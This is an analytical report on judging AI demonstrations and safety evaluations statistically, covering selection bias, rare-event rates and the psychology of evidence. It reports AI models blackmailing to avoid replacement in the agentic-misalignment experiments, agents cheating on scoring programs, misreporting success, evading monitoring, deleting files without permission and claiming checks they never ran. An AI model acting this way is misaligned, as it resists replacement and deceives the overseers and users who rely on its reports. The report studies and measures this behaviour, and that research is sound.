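Sceptics also pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial motive, because it was preparing to sell shares, and that outsiders couldn't test the model. Defenders replied that companies don't usually advertise by publishing long accounts of their products' dangers and their own mistakes. A company that wants to impress investors is more likely to hide weak results, but Anthropic had published the 4.4% itself, and people who quoted only the 72% left it out.

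### What a report should disclose

Readers can't correct for selection unless they know how it happened. A report on a demonstration should therefore include:

- **The number of attempts.** This should cover other prompts, other versions of the model and runs that someone stopped early. A report on a benchmark score should say how many variants the developer tested.
- **Human help.** Readers need to know who picked the approach, who corrected mistakes, and whether a person or a program chose the best answer.
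- **The cost.** A useful figure includes the failed attempts. If each attempt costs $50 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $5,000 on average. The report should also say whether customers will get the same model with the same computing power, which they didn't with o3.
- **The choice of task.** A task that outsiders named in advance is better evidence than one the developer picked after seeing the results. The report should say what the alternatives were and whether the model could have seen the answer, as GPT-5 had with the Erdős problems.
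- **The failures.** Results on similar tasks show how far the success extends. Anthropic's test without the two bugs was more informative about new software than the headline figure.

If a report leaves out the number of attempts, readers have to guess. Suppose the evaluator who started at 20% thinks it equally likely that the developer made one attempt or 20. The developer would then have a success to publish 75% of the time with a capable model and 53% of the time with an incapable one. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, so the evaluator's belief rises to only 26%.

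If the developer could prove that it had made only one attempt, the belief would rise to 50%. It could prove this by announcing the task and date in advance and letting an outsider watch. A developer whose model succeeds at the first attempt therefore gains from disclosure. If such developers routinely disclose their attempts, readers have good reason to suspect that developers who don't disclose theirs needed many attempts.

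## What one case of misbehaviour shows about a model

Researchers who look for misbehaviour in AI models try many prompts and publish the ones that produce it. A published case proves that a model can misbehave, but it usually leaves open how often the model does so and under what conditions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) accordingly defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities.

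### Clean tests and billions of uses

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses on average. A tester who runs 1,000 trials has about a 99% chance (0.99999^1000) of seeing no harmful cases. If people then use the model a billion times, it will do the harmful thing about 10,000 times. An incident in the news therefore doesn't show that the testers were careless or that the model has become worse.

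Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean test can exclude. If the behaviour has a rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model misbehaves at a low rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials falls to about 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. An evaluator who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A beta-binomial update from a uniform prior gives almost the same limit.

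| Trials without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |

To show that a model misbehaves no more than once in a billion uses, a tester would need three billion clean trials.

A single case is also compatible with a wide range of rates. If a tester sees exactly one case in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If nobody reports the number of trials, the case shows only that the rate is above zero.

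The rule assumes that the tester notices every case. If a monitoring program catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations, none of which specifically prompted them to cheat. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating that its analysis tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

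The trials must also resemble real use. A model's answers to a thousand polite questions about cooking provide almost no evidence of how it would behave as an agent with access to a company's email.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails. According to the system card (the safety report released with the model), which Willison quotes, the emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. The result attracted a lot of media attention.

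Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, extended this work to 16 leading models from several developers. They placed each model in an imaginary company with a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails on its own. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer behaved harmfully at least some of the time when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

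In one version of the blackmail scenario, run 100 times per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment also had a control condition, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a chart from the study that marks this condition as free of problems and the other three combinations of threat and goal conflict as potentially harmful. Random malfunction is therefore a poor explanation, since it would have affected the control condition too.

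More runs would add little to these results. For 96 attempts in 100 runs, the 95% interval is already only about 90% to 98%. What the experiment can't show is how often a model in real use will face such a situation:

overall rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

Suppose a model attempts blackmail 96% of the time when a particular situation arises. If that situation arises in one session out of 10 million, the model will attempt blackmail about 96 times in a billion sessions. If it arises in one out of 10,000, the model will attempt it about 96,000 times in the same number of sessions. The experiment measured only the 96% rate, and how often the situation arises could easily be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

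The rates also apply only to those models, which their developers have since replaced. Good behaviour from a newer model in the same scenario wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the scenario is now so well known that the model may have encountered it in training. Aengus Lynch, first author of *Agentic Misalignment*, has acknowledged that models might eagerly act unethically in scenarios that researchers haven't yet tried.

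### The comparison with ape language

A month after the blackmail study, a team at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of the field of research on AI "scheming". Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

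The ape research at first seemed a great success. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers wrote down such moments without working out how often an impressive combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's most famous "sentences" was a 16-sign string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

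Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including its reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit into helping it solve a CAPTCHA. When retelling it, people often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. For example, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts, its behaviour has the same structure, but nobody would call it dangerous.

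They also object to words such as "willing" and "pretending". A model can play many roles, as an actor can, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown that he wants to hurt anyone.

They point out that the scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think the study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how often models would do so in the real world.

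The criticism that a demonstration is only an anecdote doesn't fit the blackmail study, because the researchers tested 16 models and included a condition without pressure. A stronger criticism is that this condition can't distinguish a model pursuing its goal from one completing the story the emails seem to set up, since removing the threat also removes the story. A better control would keep the threat and the affair but give the model an honest way to object, and a model that still chose blackmail would be more worrying.

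Defenders of such research can reply that an existence proof doesn't need a typical setting. If a company says its model would never blackmail anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however strange the circumstances. Some researchers claim only that the behaviour can occur. For example, a study in which a model traded on inside information and lied about it describes its single example as "an existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

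A stress test is meant to search for the worst conditions. Lynch and colleagues wanted to find risky behaviour before it caused real harm. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary trials has only a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 trials. If a particular kind of pressure raises the rate to 50%, a tester who applies it will probably see the behaviour within a few runs.

Summerfield and colleagues respond to the argument about worst cases with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repeated observation can show which. The example is a good objection to conclusions drawn from a single transcript, but a weaker one when the behaviour appears in 96 runs out of 100. Even then, they could still say that repeating one scenario a hundred times shows only how the model responds to that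 scenario.

They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. Bayes' rule supports them here, since the size of a possible harm isn't evidence that the harm is likely. The size does affect which precautions are worthwhile at a given probability.

Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect in one respect, because apes' abilities were fixed, whereas AI models improve every few months. That makes early warnings more valuable, and they accept that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every control. But they point out that nobody knows whether the propensity to scheme grows with the capability, so researchers need to test for the two separately.

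The blackmail study therefore justified a large change of belief for anyone who thought safety training had made such behaviour impossible, but a much smaller change in anyone's estimate of how often office assistants will blackmail their users.

### Rates of cheating

Measured rates are more useful for comparing models. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by fooling the program that scores their work. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table combines scores from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

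| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every model in the table cheated at least once, so a published example of cheating could have come from any of them. If someone tests an unidentified model once and it cheats, that result is 78 times as probable with Gemini 3.8 Flash as with GPT-6.2 Astra. If they instead run 500 trials and publish one example of cheating, the result is only about 1.02 times as probable with Flash, because even Astra has about a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 trials.

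The scores are less precise than their decimal places imply. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about the same as 140 independent runs would produce. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of one or two percentage points is too small a basis for choosing between models.

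As with average success rates, very different models can have the same score. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, but it would be useless to someone whose work resembles that scenario.

The rate also depends heavily on what an agent has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before their teammates had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

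In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found cheating in 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour and in 2% of the rest. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone can therefore be far too low for agents working in teams. The rule of three also fails here, because it holds only when one case doesn't make the next more likely.

The harm from cheating can grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, according to The Decoder.

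### Rates in real work

Gray Swan's scenarios are still artificial, so its scores can't be used to estimate how many users will encounter misbehaviour. Records of real work come closer to the rate that users experience. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two behaviours, misrepresenting success and evading monitoring. Severe cases of each appeared in about 2% of sessions. With that many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, although the agents' users may not be typical.

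In October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Users on Arena give agents tasks such as writing code, doing research, planning projects and creating documents. The index shows alignment improving from one generation of models to the next, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

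Grok 4.7 is among the highest-scoring models on Arena's index, yet it cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Both results can be right, because Gray Swan counts one kind of misbehaviour in scenarios chosen to reveal it, while Arena scores conduct across whatever its users request. Those requests may rarely give an agent a reason to cheat. A model can also look better in real sessions because nobody can reliably check its work there. Gray Swan's figure is more relevant to a buyer who plans to leave an agent alone with an automated scoring program.

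Even 90,000 sessions aren't many for detecting rare events. If Arena had divided them equally among the 27 models, each would have had about 3,300. A behaviour that never appeared in one model's sessions could still occur in about 1 in every 1,100 sessions.

Comparing two low rates is harder still. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of flags. A fall from 200 to 100 would almost certainly reflect a real difference, but with a fall from 6 to 3, two equally well-behaved models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance.

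Collections of incidents can't show how often a model misbehaves, because they don't count the sessions that nobody reported. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports from users and classes 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That percentage is a share of complaints, not of all sessions. Nobody knows how many unreported sessions went well, or how many went badly without the user noticing. The number of reports could also rise because more people are using the models. The reports are still useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that testers hadn't thought to look for.

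### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model based on only thousands of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a sample of that size how a model will behave over billions of queries.

An ordinary test records whether the model misbehaved on each prompt. If it never did, the test can't distinguish a prompt that had a one in a million chance of producing misbehaviour from one that had a one in a trillion chance. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it even when it is tiny, for instance by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

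The method then uses only the most dangerous prompts in the sample to measure how the largest elicitation probability grows with sample size. Statisticians use similar reasoning to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the largest probability by the same factor. The table gives an invented example in which the factor is two thirds.

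| Number of prompts | Largest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no misbehaviour. But the forecast implies that a million prompts will include one on which the model misbehaves about once in every 15 attempts, and a user who finds that prompt can run it repeatedly.

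Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts can work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But because the forecasts are extrapolations, a small error in the measured trend can produce a large error in the forecast. They also depend on future prompts coming from the same mixture as the sample. If the sample contains only ordinary office requests, and people later give the model control of a company's email during a dispute over its replacement, the forecast won't cover the model's behaviour there. Testers would have to build that situation deliberately, as Lynch and colleagues did.

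## How people respond to vivid evidence

When researchers say they built a scenario to provoke misbehaviour, readers don't always take that into account. In an experiment by the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), people's attitudes to welfare became less positive after they learned about one person who abused the system. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, this happened whether the researchers described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients.

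A story about an atypical person can still justify some change of belief, for instance in someone who thought that nobody abused the system, but it should count for less than a story about a typical person. Likewise, an AI demonstration should count for less if it was picked from many attempts. In the earlier example, a success on the only attempt should raise the evaluator's belief from 20% to 50%, but a success picked from 20 hidden attempts should raise it only to 21%. Someone who ignores how a case was chosen will reach 50% both times, even if the developer discloses the other attempts.

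### Vivid and plain versions of a message

Early evidence that vivid presentation makes a message more persuasive was poor. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory research in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, noted that vividness often made no difference, but sometimes made people's attitudes more favourable and sometimes less. They proposed that the result depends on which thoughts come to mind. A vivid AI demonstration, for example, might remind an enthusiast of other successes and a sceptic of earlier demonstrations that disappointed.

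Later research found a modest average effect. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid version of a message, such as a photograph, or a plain one, such as a scientific diagram. Vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone who saw the vivid version has about a 59% chance of a more favourable attitude than someone who saw the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference.

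The true effect may be smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and dropping weak results raises the overall figure. Their table also includes three experiments by Amos and Spears, which found effects on attitudes of 0.37 with 220 people, 0.96 with 84 and 1.52 with 53. Small experiments are noisy, so if researchers mostly publish the ones that work, the smallest will tend to show the largest effects. Three experiments are too few to prove that this happened.

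People may also overestimate how much vividness persuades them. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, but it didn't change their attitudes more than a plain one did. A commentator who says a new demo will convince everybody may be making the same mistake.

None of these experiments can show whether people overreacted to vivid evidence. If a vivid version persuades more people than a plain one with the same content, at least one group is responding to something besides the content. But people might be underrating the plain version because they barely read it.

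A single case may influence people for reasons other than how it is presented. Freling et al. (2014) cite a large body of research in which anecdotes influenced people's judgments more than statistics did. If so, describing a demonstration more plainly would only partly solve the problem, because readers would still give one case more weight than a table of test results.

### Strong evidence and weak evidence

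Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that whether people react too much or too little to evidence depends largely on how strong it is. Two older accounts also predict which of these errors people will make.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, which depends on factors such as sample size. They found that people give too much importance to strength and too little to weight.

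Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that it favours heads, because heads lead tails by three in both cases. Three out of three looks much more convincing, but either result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and should raise a 50% belief that the coin favours heads to 77%.

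Griffin and Tversky told people that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time and asked which side it was. People were more confident that it was heads after seeing three heads out of three than after seeing ten out of seventeen, although the two results are equally strong evidence. A striking demonstration of an AI model is like the three heads, and a long series of tests in which the model does slightly better than its rival is like the seventeen tosses. If Griffin and Tversky are right, people will be too impressed by the demonstration and not impressed enough by the tests. This applies to beliefs about how often a model succeeds, since a single success, such as a proof that has been checked, can settle whether it can do something at all.

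Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people detect change and found, in Augenblick and colleagues' summary, that people react too much to the signal itself and too little to the environment that produces it. Suppose the pace of progress changes in only 2% of months, and a certain kind of news is 1.5 times as likely in those months. The news should raise the probability of a change from 2% to 3%. If the pace instead changes in 20% of months and the news is nine times as likely in those months, the probability should rise from 20% to 69%. Someone who reacts in much the same way to both will overreact in the first case and underreact in the second.

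For AI, this account predicts that people will conclude too often that the pace of progress has changed if real changes are rare and demonstrations are a noisy sign of them. It predicts that they will conclude this too rarely if changes are common and the evidence is clear. AI in 2026 is a mixed case, since the pace has changed several times but a single demonstration is still a noisy sign of a change. Most people react without a threshold like the one Glicko-boost uses to allow for this noise.

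Augenblick and colleagues start from the idea that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. Because people are unsure how strong the evidence is, they treat its strength as closer to average than it is, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and estimated how likely each deck was. The more the decks differed, the stronger the evidence was. If the green deck is 55% spades and the purple one 45%, a single spade should raise the belief that the deck is green from 50% to 55%. When the correct answer was below 60%, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong. They changed their beliefs too little when the correct answer was two thirds or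 more. Most earlier experiments had used only fairly strong evidence, which helps explain why psychologists had concluded that people nearly always react too little.

A 2023 draft of the paper fits a formula to the answers. Measuring the strength of evidence by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, it is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The two strengths are equal when an evaluator who starts at 50% should end at about 64%. The table applies the formula to earlier examples in this report, all for an evaluator who starts at 20%.

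| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Belief the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success picked from 20 attempts | 1.07 | 21% | 22% |
| A good pelican after the test became famous | 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| A success at the only attempt | 4 | 50% | 44% |
| A good pelican before the test became famous | 12 | 75% | 59% |

The formula describes how people judge cards, so these predictions are only rough. In a follow-up experiment with uneven starting beliefs, people also gave those beliefs slightly too little weight, but the main pattern remained.

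The table's figures are for people who know how the evidence came about. Someone who doesn't know about the other 19 attempts will treat the published success as the only attempt and reach 44% instead of 21%. That is an error of 23 percentage points, compared with about one point for misjudging weak evidence.

In another part of the card experiment, people could buy up to three pieces of evidence, and they bought too many weak pieces and too few strong ones. They also gave too little weight to how many pieces they received, as Griffin and Tversky would predict. If people follow AI news in the same way, they will spend too much time on individual demos and too little on long, careful evaluations.

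The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game progressed. The fans reacted too much to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence about the result, and too little to one in the fourth. The researchers also applied Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement in beliefs to over 5 million sports-betting transactions and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by about the right amount or too little.

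Many questions about AI won't be answered for years, so this result predicts that people will overreact to today's news about them. The P versus NP market fits this prediction if Mowshowitz was right to call its jump an overreaction, since the market had more than a year left before it closed. The theory applies less well when people disagree about which conclusion the evidence supports, and Augenblick and colleagues expect people to underreact in that case.

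Other recent work supports the basic pattern but adds exceptions. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) points out that people mostly react too little in laboratory experiments but too much in surveys about the economy, especially over long horizons. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, as is true of many AI demonstrations. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who ignore one feature of the evidence overrate weak signals and underrate strong ones, but ignoring several can break this pattern. The strength of an AI demonstration depends on the task, the number of attempts and the amount of human help, among other things, so nobody can predict from its strength alone whether people will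 overrate or underrate it.

### What people infer from one AI answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

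For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, which doesn't suggest that they treat every success as a sign of general ability. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. That difference can be reasonable, since someone who expects a model to succeed 80% of the time should be four times as surprised by a failure as by a success.

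*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found, by contrast, that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Both results can be right if people generalise widely among tasks that seem related and hardly at all between tasks that don't. That habit causes mistakes when a model's abilities are uneven in unexpected ways. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where Claire ended up in a football team after a series of swaps. This raised people's expectations for a nearly identical question about Alice, which the model got wrong.

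Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally, and lowest when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the small model Alpaca). But each score is a share of the highest total that model could have earned, so when wrong answers dominate the score, GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer of them. The result suggests that people are slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, but it doesn't show that they would be better off using Alpaca.

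### Tasks that are hard for people

People also judge an AI's success by how hard the task would be for a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from school tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and those they found hard.

In an experiment with 911 people, participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated its performance on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

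Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants ChatGPT's answer to one question and asked them to revise their prediction of whether it would answer another correctly. The researchers estimated that a success on a question that 87% of people got wrong raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that 7% got wrong. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

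People can keep making this mistake after seeing many results. In a second experiment, 117 participants each made 60 choices between giving a question to a person and giving it to an AI, and saw the result each time. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions. But 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and a typing effect, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

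A field experiment produced similar results with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Parents and expectant parents saw real but useless answers, some with more understandable mistakes than others. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might make the understandable mistake of advising where to install one, or the stranger mistake of recommending baby food. The stranger mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did, although most of its answers were very useful. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

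These experiments clearly show that people react to human difficulty and human-like mistakes. It's harder to show that they are wrong to do so, because that depends on how often good and bad models produce such results, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested only one model in each setting. If bad chatbots confuse car seats with baby food much more often than good ones, parents who knew nothing about Dewey were right to take the strange answer more seriously. The choices between people and AI are better evidence that people judge wrongly, because participants had seen the results of dozens of their own decisions.

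For AI demonstrations, these results predict that people will be too excited when a model does something that is hard for people but easy for models, and too scornful when a model makes a silly mistake. The Riemann proof is a poor example of misplaced excitement, because earlier AI systems had failed at the problem too.

### After a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found a similar reaction to the mistakes of simpler algorithms. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a person. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

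People don't distrust algorithms from the start, though. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people generally prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, but acknowledge the research on how people react after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. High expectations could explain part of the loss of trust. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of predictions about ChatGPT gave it a 100% chance of success, compared with 14% of those about people. Anyone certain that a machine would be right has to revise that belief when it is wrong. But high expectations can't justify choosing the less accurate forecaster after seeing the other outperform it.

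A demonstration of failure may therefore reduce trust too much, particularly if it's the first mistake people have seen. An engineer who watches an agent delete a file may go back to doing the work by hand, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes overall. The forecasting experiments are less relevant to blackmail or deception, because a forecasting error isn't evidence of how a system treats its users.

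### Newer models

The models in these studies are old. A leading model of late 2026 would answer nearly all the school mathematics questions correctly, so people would no longer be too optimistic in expecting it to get the easy ones right. The specific mistakes that Vafa and colleagues found in Llama-2 are also out of date.

People's inferences from a model's success may have changed less than the models have, because those inferences depend on beliefs about which tasks are difficult. Models' abilities remain uneven, so the belief that a task easy for a person must be easy for a machine can still mislead people. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies of tasks with easy and difficult versions, and finds that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. This fits the older results, although an AI can answer a simple question correctly and still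 save the user no time.

People have also had several more years of experience with AI. Vafa and colleagues warned that people may generalise differently as they come to understand the models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time. In the card experiments, people with more practice made smaller errors, but the problem they were learning stayed the same, whereas users of AI have to learn about a new model every few months. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore good evidence that people can misjudge AI in these ways, but poor evidence of how large the errors are now.

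### Whether to discount every vivid case

People do overreact to some vivid cases, but a rule of always moving half as far as feels right can correct a small overreaction while making a large underreaction much worse. Under the formula from the card experiments, if the evaluator knows that a success came from 20 attempts, the rule lowers the resulting belief from 22% to 21%, which is correct. For the good pelican before the test became famous, it lowers the belief from 59% to 40%, further from the correct figure of 75%.

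A discount helps more when the other attempts are undisclosed, because it would lower the belief from 44% to 32%, closer to the correct 21%. But if there was only one attempt, the correct belief is 50%, so the discount makes the error worse. Asking how many attempts there were is more useful than discounting, because the answer can move the belief in either direction.

A blanket discount also wouldn't correct the mistake in the welfare experiment, because people who changed their views half as much would still have treated the typical and the atypical person alike.

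## What labs and governments should do after a demonstration

Someone who correctly allows for selection, difficulty and their own psychology still has only an estimate of how likely the danger is. To decide what to do, they also need to know how much harm acting would prevent and what downsides it would have. Precautions can be justified even if the danger remains unlikely after a demonstration.

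### When an unlikely danger is worth acting on

Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not a danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is real. If the probability of danger is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

For example, an AI company could add safeguards to a new model for $2 million. The safeguards would prevent $100 million of damage if the model has a dangerous capability, so the threshold for adding them is a 2% chance that it does. The company thinks the chance is 1%. At that chance, the safeguards would prevent $1 million of damage on average, which is less than they cost.

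Then the model does something that is four times as likely if it has the capability as if it doesn't. The odds that it has the capability rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is a probability of 3.9%. The safeguards now prevent $3.9 million of damage on average, so the company should add them, even though there is still a 96% chance that the model lacks the capability. People who say the model is probably harmless may therefore agree about the evidence with people who want safeguards.

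The same demonstration doesn't always change the decision, as the table shows for a threshold of 2%.

| Belief before | Belief after a likelihood ratio of 4 | Should the company act? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | No |
| 1% | 3.9% | Yes, because of the demonstration |
| 5% | 17% | Yes, and it should have acted earlier |

*L* includes only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the $100 million in damage, the threshold would be 4%, just above the company's new estimate. A company that would bear only $10 million of the damage, and counts only its own losses, has a threshold of 20%. This gap between a company's losses and total losses is one of the main economic arguments for regulation.

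For catastrophes, the probability that justifies a precaution can be so low that a demonstration hardly matters. A $1 billion precaution against a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. People can also imagine more catastrophes than anyone could afford to prevent, and a drastic precaution, such as stopping all AI development, could itself cause large losses by delaying new medicines.

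### Follow-up tests and temporary measures

Before spending $2 million on safeguards, the company could run another test. Suppose the test detects the capability 90% of the time when the model has it and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result would raise the probability that the model has the capability from 3.9% to 27%, and a negative result would lower it to 0.4%. The company would add the safeguards only after a positive result, which has a 13% chance.

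On average, this plan costs $0.26 million for safeguards and $0.39 million for damage that the test fails to predict, a total of $0.65 million. Adding the safeguards without testing costs $2 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1.35 million for the test.

A test has no value for a decision that it can't change. If the company had started with a probability of 40%, even a negative result would only lower it to 7%, and the company should add the safeguards either way.

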